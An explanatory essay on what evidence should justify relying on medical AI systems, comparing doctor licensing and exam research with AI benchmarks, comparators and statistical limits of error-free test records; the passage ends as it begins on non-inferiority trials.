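# The evidence needed before AI systems are trusted with medical decisions

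## What it means to rely on a medical AI system, and what can count as evidence

Medical AI is software that has learned from data to do work that once needed a clinician. Some systems read scans. Others draft notes and treatment plans, sort patients by urgency or, in a pilot in at least one US state, renew prescriptions. Before a regulator, hospital or doctor relies on such a system, someone has to show that it is fit for the job, but there is no agreement yet on what evidence would show this. The same problem has long existed for human clinicians, and examiners and supervisors judge them by what they know and do, without inspecting their brains. Most current AI systems are also hard to inspect, even for the people who built them, which raises the question of whether a good enough record should be enough evidence for them too.

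Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, posted a version of that question on Twitter on 20 February 2020. According to *Bias and the Myth of the Objective Average*, he described a cancer patient who must choose between "a black box AI surgeon that cannot explain how it works", with a 90% cure rate, and a human surgeon with an 80% cure rate. (People can see a black box's inputs and outputs but not how it works.) "Do you want the AI surgeon to be illegal?" Hinton asked. He did not claim that the human surgeon could explain anything. Business Reporter's *When it comes to AI* describes an earlier version of the dilemma, from a debate around a 2018 competition on explainable machine learning, in which one of the two options was a human surgeon who could explain every step but had a 15% chance of killing the patient.

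Three questions are mixed together here: whether the system performs well, whether anyone knows why, and who is responsible when it fails. By making up his figures, Hinton assumed an answer to the question about performance, which in practice takes years of work to settle.

Even if the cure rates are accurate, they don't show whether some groups of patients do worse than others. The AI researcher Kate Crawford replied that she wanted to talk about the 10% whom the AI surgeon does not cure. If its training data contained too many white men, it might do consistently worse for women and Black patients, and the right choice of surgeon would then depend on the patient. Suppose, for illustration, that 80 in every 100 patients have tumours like those in the training data, and that the AI cures 95% of them but only 70% of the other 20. Its average is still 90% (76 cures plus 14), but a patient in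 the smaller group would do better with the human surgeon, provided that the surgeon's 80% cure rate holds for that group.

*Bias and the Myth of the Objective Average* adds that the choice depends a great deal on whether the two surgeons fail the same patients. If the human would also have failed every patient the AI fails, the AI is always the better choice. If they fail different patients, a hospital that could tell the cases apart beforehand would cure more people than either surgeon alone by sending each patient to the right one. The figure for the human surgeon is also an average over many surgical teams, some of which may do better than 90%. The essay concedes that the patient should pick the AI where nobody can break the figures down any further, which seems right.

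On the question of why a treatment works, medicine has a long habit of doing without an answer. *All Boxes Are Black* (2020), an essay written in response to Hinton's post, quotes the software executive Peter Wang, who observed that anyone who swallows a pill is already trading a likelihood of cure against a likelihood of complications. Hinton himself had made a similar point about doctors. In the University of Toronto's *A recipe to save lives* he scrawls a "2" on paper and asks what makes it a two; whatever features people name, he can draw a two that lacks them. Radiologists, he argues, are in the same position when they read a scan. *AI in Cardiac Imaging* accepts that the brain is a black box but points to a difference: a patient can have a conversation with a human decision-maker and probe the decision. In some decisions that conversation is a large part of what people need. *Artificial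 intelligence and medical futility* looks at cases where doctors believe further treatment would be pointless, and reports that poor transparency about expectations and reasons is a major cause of disputes over them. A more accurate prognosis with no reasons attached could leave such a dispute exactly where it was. (Whether an AI system's own explanations can supply the reasons is a separate and contested matter.)

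Hinton does not say in his post who is responsible for the errors. The philosopher Hatherley (2020), in *Limits of trust in medical AI*, imagines a system whose misdiagnosis leads to an avoidable death. Blaming the software would be misguided, he writes, so people look instead to its designers, the supervising clinician or the hospital. A cure rate cannot be used to determine which of them should be held responsible.

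### Reliance, trust and trustworthiness

Most philosophers distinguish trust from reliance, though the words are near synonyms in everyday speech. To rely on something is to plan on its happening, which a person can do despite having doubts. Trust is reliance plus something more, and philosophers have long disagreed about what that is. One common test, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* takes from the philosopher Annette Baier, is how someone can react to failure. The owner of a broken alarm clock can be disappointed but not betrayed, because only a person can betray someone. Trustworthiness is a property of the party who might be trusted, whatever attitude anyone takes toward them, and it requires at least competence and willingness.

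Hatherley illustrates the difference between reliance and trust with a burglar who has noticed that a homeowner leaves at nine every Monday. The burglar relies on her to do it again, but nobody would say that he trusts her. A man whose GP has seen him through fifteen years of chronic illness does trust the GP. On the accounts Hatherley surveys, this is because the GP has goodwill towards the patient or an obligation to him. AI systems have no goodwill and cannot bear obligations, so Hatherley concludes that they can be reliable but never trustworthy, and that the European Union's pursuit of "trustworthy AI" rests on a conceptual mistake. Some patients make a similar distinction unprompted. In the interviews for *Patients’ Views on AI for Risk Prediction in Shared Decision-Making*, people considering knee replacements discussed AI predictions of their risk. Some likened the AI to a second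 opinion, but the researchers titled the theme "Ultimately I trust the surgeon".

Hatherley's argument does not rule out a less demanding notion of trust. *When the Algorithm Speaks First*, crediting Ferrario and colleagues, defines trusting a medical algorithm as relying on it while relaxing the monitoring and control of whatever makes it reliable. In *Finding Consensus on Trust in AI in Health Care*, an international panel of experts agreed on a similar definition, in which trusting an AI system means giving it discretionary power over a specific health task. *I don’t think people are ready to trust these algorithms* discusses another view, that we may trust a system because we trust the people who develop and regulate it. However, the study's interviewees, who were discussing tools for diagnosing rare disease, said that they would also need to trust the tool's performance.

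Hatherley is probably right about what patients mean when they say they trust their doctor. But the thinner notion of trust, relying on a system with less checking, is more useful for questions of evidence, because a hospital can decide how much checking to drop, for which task, and based on what record. In this sense, a system is trustworthy for a task if its performance would justify dropping the checks.

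Reliance, trust and trustworthiness, in these senses, often occur without one another. A radiology department that runs software over every scan but still has a radiologist read each one relies on the software to catch what the radiologist misses, without trusting it. A patient who changes a dose on a chatbot's advice without asking anyone does trust it, perhaps on poor grounds. *The Challenge of Evaluating AI Products in Healthcare* (Tobey, Carr and colleagues, 2026) cites South Korean researchers who tested 11 language models for use by patients and found that none met their safety criteria. An accurate alarm that nurses have learned to dismiss is trustworthy but not trusted. *MDEF-AI*, a framework for evaluating decision-support software, describes the healthy state as "appropriate reliance", in which a clinician's confidence matches the system's actual reliability. Too much confidence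 produces automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when it should be questioned, and too little leads clinicians to reject good advice.

### Behavioural and internal evidence

Behavioural evidence, such as exam scores, cure rates and logs of daily use, comes from what a system does when given inputs. Internal evidence comes from a model's training, its parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) or its internal activity as it runs. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* borrows a distinction from Anders Søgaard that shows why internal evidence is hard to get. Training opacity means that experts cannot say how the training data led to these particular parameters, and inference opacity means that they cannot say why the model turns a given input into a given output. The step-by-step reasoning that a chatbot prints before its answer is text the system produces,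 so it counts as behavioural evidence unless somebody shows that it matches the model's internal activity.

The two kinds can work together. If developers know that a training set included few women, they have reason to suspect that the system will serve women badly. *Bias and the Myth of the Objective Average* warns against treating this suspicion as a finding, since only a study of outcomes can show whether women do worse.

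*All Boxes Are Black* discusses the theory of black boxes developed by Ranulph Glanville, a philosopher and engineer. Fully understanding a black box would require knowing how it responds to every possible interaction with its surroundings, which can be done only in trivial cases. A record of a system's behaviour therefore gives an observer only a description that has worked so far. To use that description to make predictions, the observer must assume that future cases will resemble the tested ones and that the system has not changed.

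Either assumption can fail. If the invented AI surgeon that cures 95% of typical patients and 70% of unusual ones is moved to a specialist centre where half the tumours are unusual, its cure rate falls to 82.5% with no change to the software. Once unusual tumours make up more than 60% of the cases, its cure rate falls below the human surgeon's 80%. This is distribution shift, a difference between the cases developers used to train or test a system and the cases that come up in use.

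The system may change as well. *Trust in Medical AI*, a study of diabetes apps, describes a framework from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator of drugs and medical devices, under which AI products can keep refining their functions. Many medical products also run on a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that other companies build on, and a vendor can replace that model without changing the product's name or interface.

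No two patients are identical, so "resemble" has to mean alike in whatever affects the result. Knowing something about how a drug works helps doctors identify those factors. If they know that the kidneys clear a drug, they know to worry about patients with kidney failure before any of them are harmed. With an opaque model, testers mostly have to guess which differences to try. Even someone who would pick Hinton's AI surgeon without hesitating therefore has a reason to want internal evidence.

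### Kinds of system, supervised and autonomous use

How widely a system's performance record applies also depends on the type of system. The simplest is a fixed-purpose image reader, such as software that checks photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes. It takes one kind of input and gives one of a few answers, so testers can collect photographs with known diagnoses and count its errors.

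A generative assistant for clinicians is harder to test because it produces open-ended text or other content, so nobody can list and test all its possible inputs and outputs. Such an assistant might write up a consultation or summarize a long patient record, and its worst mistake may be leaving something out. A chatbot for patients often runs on the same technology, but patients are less able than clinicians to spot an error, and they decide for themselves what to use it for. Tobey and colleagues point out that the EU's AI Act treated general chatbots as an example of limited risk, and that therapy then turned out to be one of their leading uses.

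Finally, there are agents, which take actions such as reordering a queue of patients or issuing a prescription. Tobey and colleagues quote a warning from a 2025 summit report in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* that generative and agentic tools can do so many tasks that they strain device regulation, which is usually based on a product's stated intended use. Hinton's surgeon would be an agent that physically operates on patients. Jacobs (2026), in *Rapid AI Integration in Surgery Raises Safety and Governance Concerns*, writes that AI-trained robots have removed gallbladders without direct human intervention. This shows that a machine can complete the operation, but it doesn't establish a cure rate in patients.

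Any of these kinds of system can be in supervised use, where a clinician reviews the output before it affects the patient, or in autonomous use, where the output affects care without that review. The same image reader is supervised if a doctor confirms each result and autonomous if it clears normal scans by itself. By this definition, a patient's chatbot is in autonomous use whenever the patient acts directly on its advice, even if the company that sells it would not call it autonomous.

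Supervision is only as useful as the reviewer's ability to check the system's output. *Black-box assisted medical decisions* holds that a physician may use an opaque system as a "co-pilot" when the physician can independently confirm the result, much as a writer can see a spelling mistake once the software has underlined it. That works for a suggested diagnosis that a blood test can confirm, but less well for a statement that a patient has a 12% risk of dying within a year, which the physician cannot look up. Hatherley argues that if a system outperforms doctors, they have an obligation to defer to it, and that a reviewer who always defers adds very little. ai@cam's *Reflections on the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), a commentary from Cambridge, describes how a person can end up nominally responsible for a decision that the system has in practice already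 made. Evidence for supervised use therefore has to cover the clinician and the system working together, while evidence for autonomous use has to cover the system alone.

### Who decides, and in what order the evidence comes

A regulator decides whether a company may sell a product for a stated purpose. A hospital decides whether to use it in its own wards. A clinician decides whether to act on one output for one patient, and the patient decides whether to accept the resulting care. Evidence that satisfies one of them may be of little use to another. Tobey and colleagues quote a summit report which notes that many AI tools fall outside the FDA's oversight, and that FDA clearance does not necessarily require proof of better clinical outcomes. A hospital therefore cannot infer from clearance that its patients will do better. According to ai@cam, an institution must ask whether a model is safe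 and also whether the people using it are doing so safely in that setting and for that purpose.

Premarket evidence is what a company or researchers gather before a regulator allows a product to be sold, and postmarket evidence is what accumulates afterwards. Rare harms and local misuse may only show up after sale, so some postmarket evidence is unavoidable, but it can also end up replacing evidence that should have been gathered earlier. Tobey and colleagues describe a study by researchers at Johns Hopkins, Georgetown and Yale of roughly 1,000 AI-enabled devices that the FDA had cleared. Most of the devices that publicly traded companies later recalled had no clinical testing, and many of the recalls came within a year of clearance.

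The kinds of evidence run roughly from the cheapest to the most expensive, and from written tests to the care of real patients. Written exams and benchmarks (fixed sets of test cases with a scoring rule) come first because they put nobody at risk. Next are experiments in which the system deals with simulated patients, or with members of the public or clinicians working through invented cases. Trials in live care follow, then the records of systems already in ordinary use. The reasoning a system states for its answers and inspection of the model itself are outside this sequence, because people use them mainly to learn why the system behaves as it does and whether it will continue to. Every kind of evidence except inspection of the model has a counterpart in a doctor's career.

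## How doctors are judged fit to practise, and what that judgement takes for granted

The evidence that a doctor is fit to practise is almost entirely behavioural, and collecting it takes ten years or more. Medical school comes first, and usually lasts four years after a first degree in the US and five or six years in the UK. Students spend much of the later part on hospital wards, where senior doctors watch them work.

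US students must also pass the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE), which has three parts called Steps. Step 1 tests the science behind medicine with about 280 multiple-choice questions in one eight-hour day, according to USMLE (2024). USMLE's *Exam Resources* lists up to 318 more questions for Step 2 and up to 412 for Step 3, which also has 13 simulated cases. In total, a candidate answers about 1,000 questions in 33 hours. State medical boards rely heavily on the results when deciding whom to license.

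The US also used to test candidates with actors playing patients, but that exam ended in 2021, according to AMBOSS, a study platform for medical students. *Fitness to practise sanctions in UK doctors are predicted by poor performance* (Wakeford, Ludka and colleagues, 2018) describes an earlier campaign against the exam, in which 16,000 people signed a petition. Critics objected to the exam's cost and the lack of evidence that it made patients safer. The UK has kept its practical exams. The General Medical Council (GMC), which regulates UK doctors, requires every medical degree awarded from the 2024/25 academic year to include both a knowledge test and an assessment of clinical and professional skills. The University of Buckingham tells its students that the aim is "a common threshold for safe practice".

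New doctors then work under supervision. In the US, residency lasts three years for a general internist and about seven for a neurosurgeon. UK doctors do two foundation years and then train in a specialty. Supervisors give trainees more independence as they improve, and many programmes organise this around "entrustable professional activities", which the Dutch medical educator Olle ten Cate proposed in 2005. Each activity is a piece of real work, such as admitting a patient with a common emergency. For each one, supervisors decide whether the trainee may watch only, act with a supervisor in the room, act with a supervisor within call, act alone, or supervise others. A supervisor might let a resident hand over a ward alone but still stand beside her when she puts a line into a large vein.

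At the end of residency, most US doctors take a certification exam, usually written, set by a specialty board. Emergency physicians must also pass an oral exam, according to *Association between American Board of Emergency Medicine certification performance and severe state* (2025). In the UK, trainees sit royal college exams, which combine multiple-choice papers with a clinical exam.

After that, there are fewer checks. UK doctors go through revalidation, in which they regularly show the GMC that they are up to date and fit to practise. According to the American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM, 2025), US internists can take an exam every ten years or, since 2022, answer up to 30 open-book questions a quarter and receive a pass or fail decision after five years. ABIM says 85% of the doctors due for assessment in 2026 chose the quarterly questions.

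Regulators mostly wait for a complaint before they review a doctor's fitness to practise. In the UK, the General Medical Council investigates complaints and sends the serious ones to an independent tribunal, which can restrict doctors' practice, suspend them or strike them off. Wakeford and colleagues counted 6,158 doctors with a sanction of some kind between 2008 and early 2017, or 1.6% of the 380,583 on the register.

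### Whether good marks mean better care

Researchers study whether these assessments work by linking doctors' exam records to their patients' later outcomes, adjusting for how ill the patients were. They cannot run an experiment because nobody would license a random sample of people who had failed.

John Norcini and colleagues compared doctors' licensing exam scores with their patients' deaths in hospital. They studied nearly 200,000 hospital stays in Pennsylvania from 2017 to 2019, for five common conditions including heart failure, pneumonia and stroke. The stays involved more than 1,750 doctors (USMLE, 2023). For each standard deviation increase in the doctor's score, the patient's odds of dying in hospital were 5.5% lower. About two-thirds of doctors score within one standard deviation of the average.

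Abulela, Jurich and colleagues (2025), in *Are Physicians' USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality?*, reanalysed the same data with a model that separates the doctor's effect from the hospital's. They kept one stay for each of 150,907 patients and found nearly the same result, 6% lower odds of death (95% confidence interval 1% to 11%). About 2.7% of these patients died, so a 6% reduction means between one and two fewer deaths per 1,000 patients.

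Using the same model, Abulela and colleagues attributed 5% of the variation in patients' likelihood of death to differences between doctors and 12% to differences between hospitals. Adding the exam score to the model left the estimated variation between doctors at 0.19, unchanged to two decimal places, so the score explains very little of that variation.

The Sheriff of Sodium's *Journal Club* (2024), a blog post on Norcini's study, lists nine objections to it. The researchers worked for one of the organisations that own the exam, candidates' fees paid for the work, and outsiders cannot repeat it because they don't have the scores. A patient in hospital depends on a whole team, so crediting survival to one doctor is doubtful. High scorers also get into better residencies, so the score may only identify doctors who went on to receive better training. The reanalysis partly answers the objection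 about teams by taking the hospital into account, but it leaves the one about residencies unanswered. Its researchers also had the same employer's data and the same interest in the result.

A larger study, *Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores* (Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues, 2024), compared the exam with supervisors' judgement. US internal medicine programmes must rate their residents against "milestones" of progress, and Hauer, Vandergrift and colleagues had noted in *Correlations Between Ratings on the Resident Annual Evaluation Summary* (2016) that these ratings still needed evidence of validity. To look for that evidence, Gray and colleagues followed 6,898 newly trained hospitalists (doctors who look after hospital inpatients) through 455,120 stays by patients on Medicare, the US insurance scheme for older people, and compared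 doctors within the same hospital.

Patients whose doctor scored in the top quarter on the certification exam were 8.0% less likely to die within seven days than patients whose doctor scored in the bottom quarter. Since 3.5% of all patients died within that time, the gap is about three deaths per 1,000 stays. The supervisors' ratings did not clearly predict deaths. Patients of highly rated doctors had a death rate 2.7% higher than patients of poorly rated ones, but this difference could easily be due to chance, and the confidence interval also includes a death rate about 5% lower. Supervisors who know a resident personally may be reluctant to give low marks. Medical Xpress (2024) reports that the researchers still think the ratings are useful for running a training programme.

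Gray works for ABIM, which sets the exam, so the complaint about interested parties applies here too. His later study of the quarterly questions, which ABIM announced in 2025, again found an 8% lower seven-day death rate for doctors in the top quarter. However, the patients came from the two years before the doctors answered the questions, so the study shows that knowledge and outcomes are correlated, not that scores predict later outcomes. Almanac's *Low-value Services and Longitudinal Knowledge Assessment Performance* (2026) summarises a newer study of 7,089 general internists, which found that those with higher scores gave their patients fewer low-value tests and treatments.

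Practical exams measure something that written exams mostly miss. *Physician Scores on a National Clinical Skills Examination as Predictors of Complaints*, by Tamblyn, Abrahamowicz and colleagues, followed all 3,424 doctors who took Canada's clinical skills exam between 1993 and 1996 and went on to practise in Ontario or Quebec. By 2005, regulators had upheld 696 complaints against them. Doctors whose communication scores were two standard deviations lower had 38% more upheld complaints, or about 1.2 more per 100 doctors each year. The communication score improved the prediction even after the researchers accounted for written answers on clinical decisions.

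It did so despite being a crude measurement, based on only three or four cases per candidate. The score's reliability (roughly, how consistently it would rank the same people if the cases changed) was between 0.25 and 0.50, where 1 is perfect. Such noise usually makes a real relationship look weaker, so good communication probably matters more than the 38% figure suggests.

In the UK, Wakeford and colleagues linked tens of thousands of royal college exam results to GMC sanctions. Doctors at the 2.5th percentile of exam marks were about 12 times as likely to have a sanction as those at the 97.5th, and clinical exams predicted sanctions better than written ones did. The risk fell steadily as marks rose, with no sudden change at the pass mark. But only about 0.5% of doctors have a sanction in their first decade after graduating, so most of the weakest candidates will have clean records for years.

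Nearly everyone in these studies had been through medical school and years of supervised work, and nearly everyone had passed their exams. The results show that marks help to rank trained doctors, but not how someone with top marks and no medical training would treat patients. Until recently no such candidate existed, but language models now pass medical exams without having treated anyone.

### How often qualified doctors are wrong

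Doctors who have met all these requirements still make many mistakes. Singh, Meyer and Thomas (2014), in *The frequency of diagnostic errors in outpatient care*, combined three studies in which reviewers searched medical records for missed chances to make a diagnosis. They estimated that about 5% of US adults, or 12 million people, experience a diagnostic error in outpatient care each year.

Diagnostic errors are more common among the sickest patients. For *Diagnostic Errors in Hospitalized Adults Who Died or Were Transferred to Intensive Care* (Auerbach and colleagues, 2024), doctors reviewed 2,428 such cases from 29 US academic hospitals and found a missed or delayed diagnosis in 23%. That rate does not apply to ordinary admissions.

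*Burden of serious harms from diagnostic error in the USA* (Newman-Toker and colleagues, 2023) gives the widest estimate. It puts the average rate of diagnostic error for a set of dangerous diseases at about 11%, ranging from 1.5% for heart attacks to 62% for spinal abscesses. It also estimates that 795,000 Americans a year die or are permanently disabled after a misdiagnosis. That total is much less certain than it looks, because it was calculated by multiplying the number of cases of each disease by error and harm rates from earlier studies. The paper's plausible range is about 600,000 to a million. Reviewers in such studies also know how the patient fared, which makes a missed diagnosis look more obvious than it was at the time. Even allowing generously for hindsight, a hospital that rejects an AI system for being wrong in 5% of cases may be sending those patients to doctors who are wrong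 more often.

### Six premises behind a short exam

Some people propose to license AI systems much as medical boards license doctors. A 33-hour exam covers a tiny part of what a doctor will meet in 30 years, so examiners who pass a candidate are inferring how that person will handle many situations the exam didn't test. They can do this because of six things that are true of nearly every human candidate but rarely stated.

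1. The candidate has ordinary human abilities, and these go together. A person who can choose the right drug for a complicated pneumonia can also tell that a patient is frightened, or that a weight of 700 kg is a typing error. No exam checks this because nobody doubts it. Wakeford and colleagues suggest that exam marks predict misconduct because the psychology that gets someone through years of hard study also underlies conduct and trust. If they are right, the exam works partly as a test of character, and that link has no reason to hold for software. AI systems fail this premise. HealthDay (2026) reports a study in which language models were highly accurate at naming the final diagnosis but did worse at listing the conditions that might explain a patient's symptoms, which is odd by human standards, since doctors normally get to the diagnosis by way of the list. Medical Economics (2026) describes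 a similar drop when researchers moved models from exam questions to text from real clinical records. Newer models may close these two gaps, but testers would still have to check for others one at a time, where an examiner of people can take them for granted.

2. Other people have watched the candidate work for years. Gray's study might seem to show that this is worthless, since supervisors' ratings predicted nothing and the exam did. But every doctor in the study had finished residency. Supervisors had corrected their mistakes along the way and had presumably stopped some colleagues from finishing. The exam may predict outcomes only among people who have had that experience. Supervisors can also ask a trainee to explain a decision, although people's accounts of their own reasoning are less dependable than they sound. An AI system arrives with no such history and fails the premise by default.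 It could come to meet it if a hospital ran the system under review for long enough, on real patients, and kept a record of what the reviewers changed.

3. The candidate changes slowly. A doctor who passed in June is much the same doctor in July, and the boards count on this when they wait five or ten years between decisions. Software can do better or far worse. A hospital that freezes a version has something that no medical board has ever had, a candidate identical to the one it examined. If the vendor swaps the underlying model overnight, the old results describe a product that no longer exists. Freezing also has a cost, because medicine moves on and a frozen system does not learn of a drug recall unless someone supplies the news.

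4. Different doctors make different mistakes. Suppose that a doctor misses one case in ten of some disease. If a second doctor's misses were unrelated to the first's, the two together would miss only one in 100. Real doctors read the same textbooks and stumble over the same unusual cases (a 62% error rate for spinal abscess cannot come from a few bad doctors), so a second opinion helps less than that. It still helps. A second copy of the same model, given the same facts, may repeat the first copy's mistake almost every time, and two products from different companies may share a foundation model. AI systems mostly fail this premise, with the consolation that a developer who finds a shared fault can correct every copy at once.

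5. Each doctor treats a limited number of patients. If a doctor with 3,000 consultations a year has a blind spot that harms one patient in 1,000, three people a year come to harm. The same blind spot in a system with a million consultations harms 1,000. On containing the damage, AI fails badly. The small numbers have a drawback of their own, however. Gray's hospitalists averaged 66 Medicare stays each, and at a death rate of 3.5% that means two or three deaths per doctor, far too few to tell a good doctor from a poor one. Medicine leans on exams partly because individual records are so thin. A widely used AI system could build up a record that no doctor could match, provided that someone collects the outcomes.

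6. The candidate has something to lose. A doctor who cuts corners risks a complaint, a tribunal and the end of a career, and knows it during every consultation. Examiners can therefore leave much of a doctor's diligence to the doctor. An AI system has no licence or income that it would mind losing, so it fails this premise. The company behind it can meet part of it, since courts can fine a company and regulators can withdraw its product. But a company answers for its product as a whole, and the threat does not make the software take more care over the patient in front of it.

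### Tests that only software can sit

Human exams are short because people get tired, examiners cost money and actors can only repeat a scene so many times. Few of these limits apply to software, and longer tests would help most where human exams are weakest. The Canadian communication score, for example, rested on three or four cases. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of a test made *k* times as long with cases of the same kind as *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*), where *r* is the original reliability. If four cases give a reliability of 0.4, 100 cases would give 0.94. No board could put every candidate through 100 acted consultations, but a developer could put a chatbot through 100 in an afternoon and thousands in a week. The formula covers only consistency, so if the cases are unlike real consultations, a longer test will measure the wrong thing more precisely.

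A tester can also give software the same case twice with one detail changed. A doctor who saw both versions would notice, so to find out whether a doctor treats women's chest pain less seriously than men's, researchers have to compare different patients or show matched cases to different doctors. If a model keeps no memory of the first version, any consistent difference between its answers comes from the detail that changed.

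Testers can also learn from repeating a case with nothing changed. Generative systems usually pick their words with some randomness, so the same question can get a right answer one time and a wrong one the next. If a system answers a question correctly 70% of the time, an exam that asks it once will mark the system simply right or wrong. Asking 100 times lets the tester estimate that rate and examine the wrong answers. Doctors' answers also vary, with tiredness and the time of day, but testers can't measure this in the same way because a doctor would remember the earlier attempts.

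## Comparators, safety margins and the number of cases needed

A hospital needs a comparator, the care or clinician to judge a system against, before it can make much use of the system's error rate. The comparator could be ideal care, as defined by clinical guidelines or a specialist panel's answers. It could also be a clinician of average ability, or the care that local patients get now, including those who get no care.

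The same system can fail by one of these standards and pass by another. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, built a benchmark from 100 cases in which a primary care doctor had written to a specialist for advice. Three doctors, at least two of them specialists, rated the possible actions in each case, such as ordering a scan or starting a drug. A system made a severe error if it recommended an action that all three rated severely harmful, or left out one that all three rated severely harmful to omit. The 24 AI systems in the main analysis made potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases.

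By the specialists' standard, a system that makes a severe error in a quarter of cases is plainly unfit to advise anyone. But the researchers also scored an imaginary doctor who did nothing in every case, which carried potential for severe harm in 37% of them. Compared with no care, even the worst system cuts that potential by a third. Wu and colleagues also gave the cases to 101 generalist physicians, and many of the AI systems outscored them, including the physicians who had AI help. (That comparison used a combined score for including good actions and avoiding bad ones, so it doesn't show that the physicians made severe errors more often.)

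Comparing the AI with doing nothing probably overstates its benefit. In every case a doctor had been worried enough to ask a specialist, so inaction was more dangerous than it would be for most patients. A patient with no doctor may also be unable to follow advice to get an urgent blood test or start a prescription drug.

UNSW (2025) reports a similarly mixed result for ERNIE Bot, a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu. In 384 trials with simulated patients who had asthma or unstable angina, it was better than Chinese primary care providers at diagnosis and at prescribing a correct drug, but 57.8% of its consultations also involved an inappropriate medication.

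The clinicians used as comparators can differ widely in specialty. *Clinical Trial Design and Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, a review of guidance, recommends comparators that reflect real practice, but it also recommends testing heart-imaging AI against cardiologists rather than general radiologists. These recommendations conflict in hospitals where general radiologists read the heart scans.

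*AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support* reviews 20 studies, of which five compared AI with specialists and three with non-specialist doctors or nurses. In another comparison, the AI found 70 of the 76 patients who had the condition, and local radiologists found 25. The review records this as a win for the AI. The AI did find far more patients, but it also raised 198 false alarms among 3,629 healthy people, compared with 25 for the radiologists, and specialists might have found many more of the 76 patients than the local radiologists did.

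### Present local care, and the objection to it

The Peterson Health Technology Institute (PHTI), a US non-profit that evaluates health technology, held a workshop on autonomous AI in November 2025. According to PHTI's *Clinical AI* (2026), participants felt strongly that AI should be compared with the care local patients currently receive. A 2003 study found that only about half of patients get the care that guidelines recommend, and only one in four US adults with high blood pressure has it under control. For many people, the realistic alternative to a well-made therapy chatbot is an unskilled therapist, an untested consumer app or nothing. Participants compared medical AI with self-driving cars, which the public expects to be nearly perfect, not just better than human drivers. If regulators hold medical AI to a similar standard, patients will keep receiving the worse care until AI meets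 it.

Keeping a system from people does harm if it is better than what they have now. This argument from the workshop doesn't depend on who made it, although the participants included developers and investors, who gain from a lower standard, and the rules kept speakers anonymous.

The main objection is that this accepts a lower standard for poorer patients. For *Ethics of Autonomous AI Clinical Trials*, Nichol, Youssef and colleagues (2026) convened 14 experts to discuss software that screens young people with diabetes for eye disease. Several feared that cheap AI would create tiers of care, with in-person examinations for well-resourced groups and only software for everyone else. At least 80% of those who rated the statement agreed that evaluators must first compare the tool with an ophthalmologist. The fear applied less to this tool, which studies had found to be more accurate than clinicians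 on average. But an ophthalmologist's examination can detect several conditions at once, and the software looks for only one.

Using present local care as the comparator also means that a system passes more easily where care is worse. Officials could then treat the problem as solved and stop trying to recruit doctors. That is a good reason to keep measuring the gap between the system and a specialist, but a poor reason to refuse the system, since refusal leaves patients with worse care. The decision to use a system this year should rest on the comparison with local care, but testers can often use the same cases to show what patients are still missing without a specialist.

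PHTI also reports a suggestion that well-resourced hospitals may expect more rigorous data while poorer ones accept less. A poor hospital may have good reason to choose a lower comparator, but it still needs enough cases to tell whether the system performs better than that comparator.

### What a record with no errors shows

Suppose that a system gets through a test without a single serious error. Its true error rate could still be above zero, because the test may have been too short to catch one. If the system makes a serious error in a fraction *p* of cases, the chance of a clean run through *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

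(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*.

This is the rule of three, and it works well for more than about 30 cases. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons when some were claiming no deaths in keyhole surgery. Drug companies use it too. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes a painkiller study in which finding no liver problems among 1,250 patients would have put the true rate below 2.4 per 1,000.

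If a medical AI system makes no serious errors in 1,000 test cases, its true rate of serious errors could still be as high as 0.3%, or 3,000 per million consultations. The true rate may be far lower, but 1,000 cases are too few to show it. Showing that serious errors occur in fewer than 1 in 10,000 cases requires about 30,000 cases with no serious errors.

Good systems will often fail such a test. If a system's true error rate is 1 in 30,000, a third of the target, it has a 37% chance of completing 30,000 cases without an error. After one error the upper bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, so the testers would need about 47,000 cases to make the same claim.

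A system's record can also look clean because nobody checked carefully for errors. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers who see "no serious adverse effects" to ask how thoroughly the researchers searched and how long they followed the patients. If reviewers notice only half of a system's serious errors, 1,000 cases with no detected errors provide only as much evidence as 500 fully checked ones, and the upper bound on the serious error rate doubles to 0.6%.

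Short tests still provide some evidence. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how far a clean result on a test of 520 prompts should shift someone's beliefs. If the question is whether a model does harm 1% or 0.5% of the time, a clean result multiplies the odds in favour of the lower rate by about 14. If the question is whether the rate is 0.1% or 0.05%, it multiplies those odds by only 1.3.

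Testers can learn much more from each case by choosing ones that safe and unsafe systems are likely to handle differently. Suppose that an unsafe system would fail a certain test case 90% of the time and a safe one 10%. By Kaur's arithmetic, one pass then provides about as much evidence as 4,400 ordinary prompts without a failure when testers are trying to distinguish a failure rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05%. However, it is difficult to know the 90% and 10% figures beforehand. The result also doesn't show how often patients will be harmed, since that depends on how often such cases occur in practice.

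Even when errors are common, a small test may not show whether a model meets the required standard. *AusClinBench* (2026) describes a benchmark based on Australian clinical policy, with a pass mark of 95%. GPT-6 Astra Pro, an OpenAI model, answered 127 of 137 items correctly, or 92.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from 87.1% to 96.0%. Because that interval includes the pass mark, the result does not establish whether the model meets it. If the model kept scoring 92.7%, the benchmark would need about 350 items to show that the model falls short.

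### Showing that a system is no worse

Human doctors make serious errors too, so a regulator may be satisfied if patients do no worse with the system than with the comparator. Because no trial can prove that two rates are exactly equal, researchers run a non-inferiority trial. They fix a margin in advance, the largest worsening they would tolerate, and try to show that the system is not worse by more than that. The trial succeeds if the whole confidence interval for the difference lies on the acceptable side of the margin.

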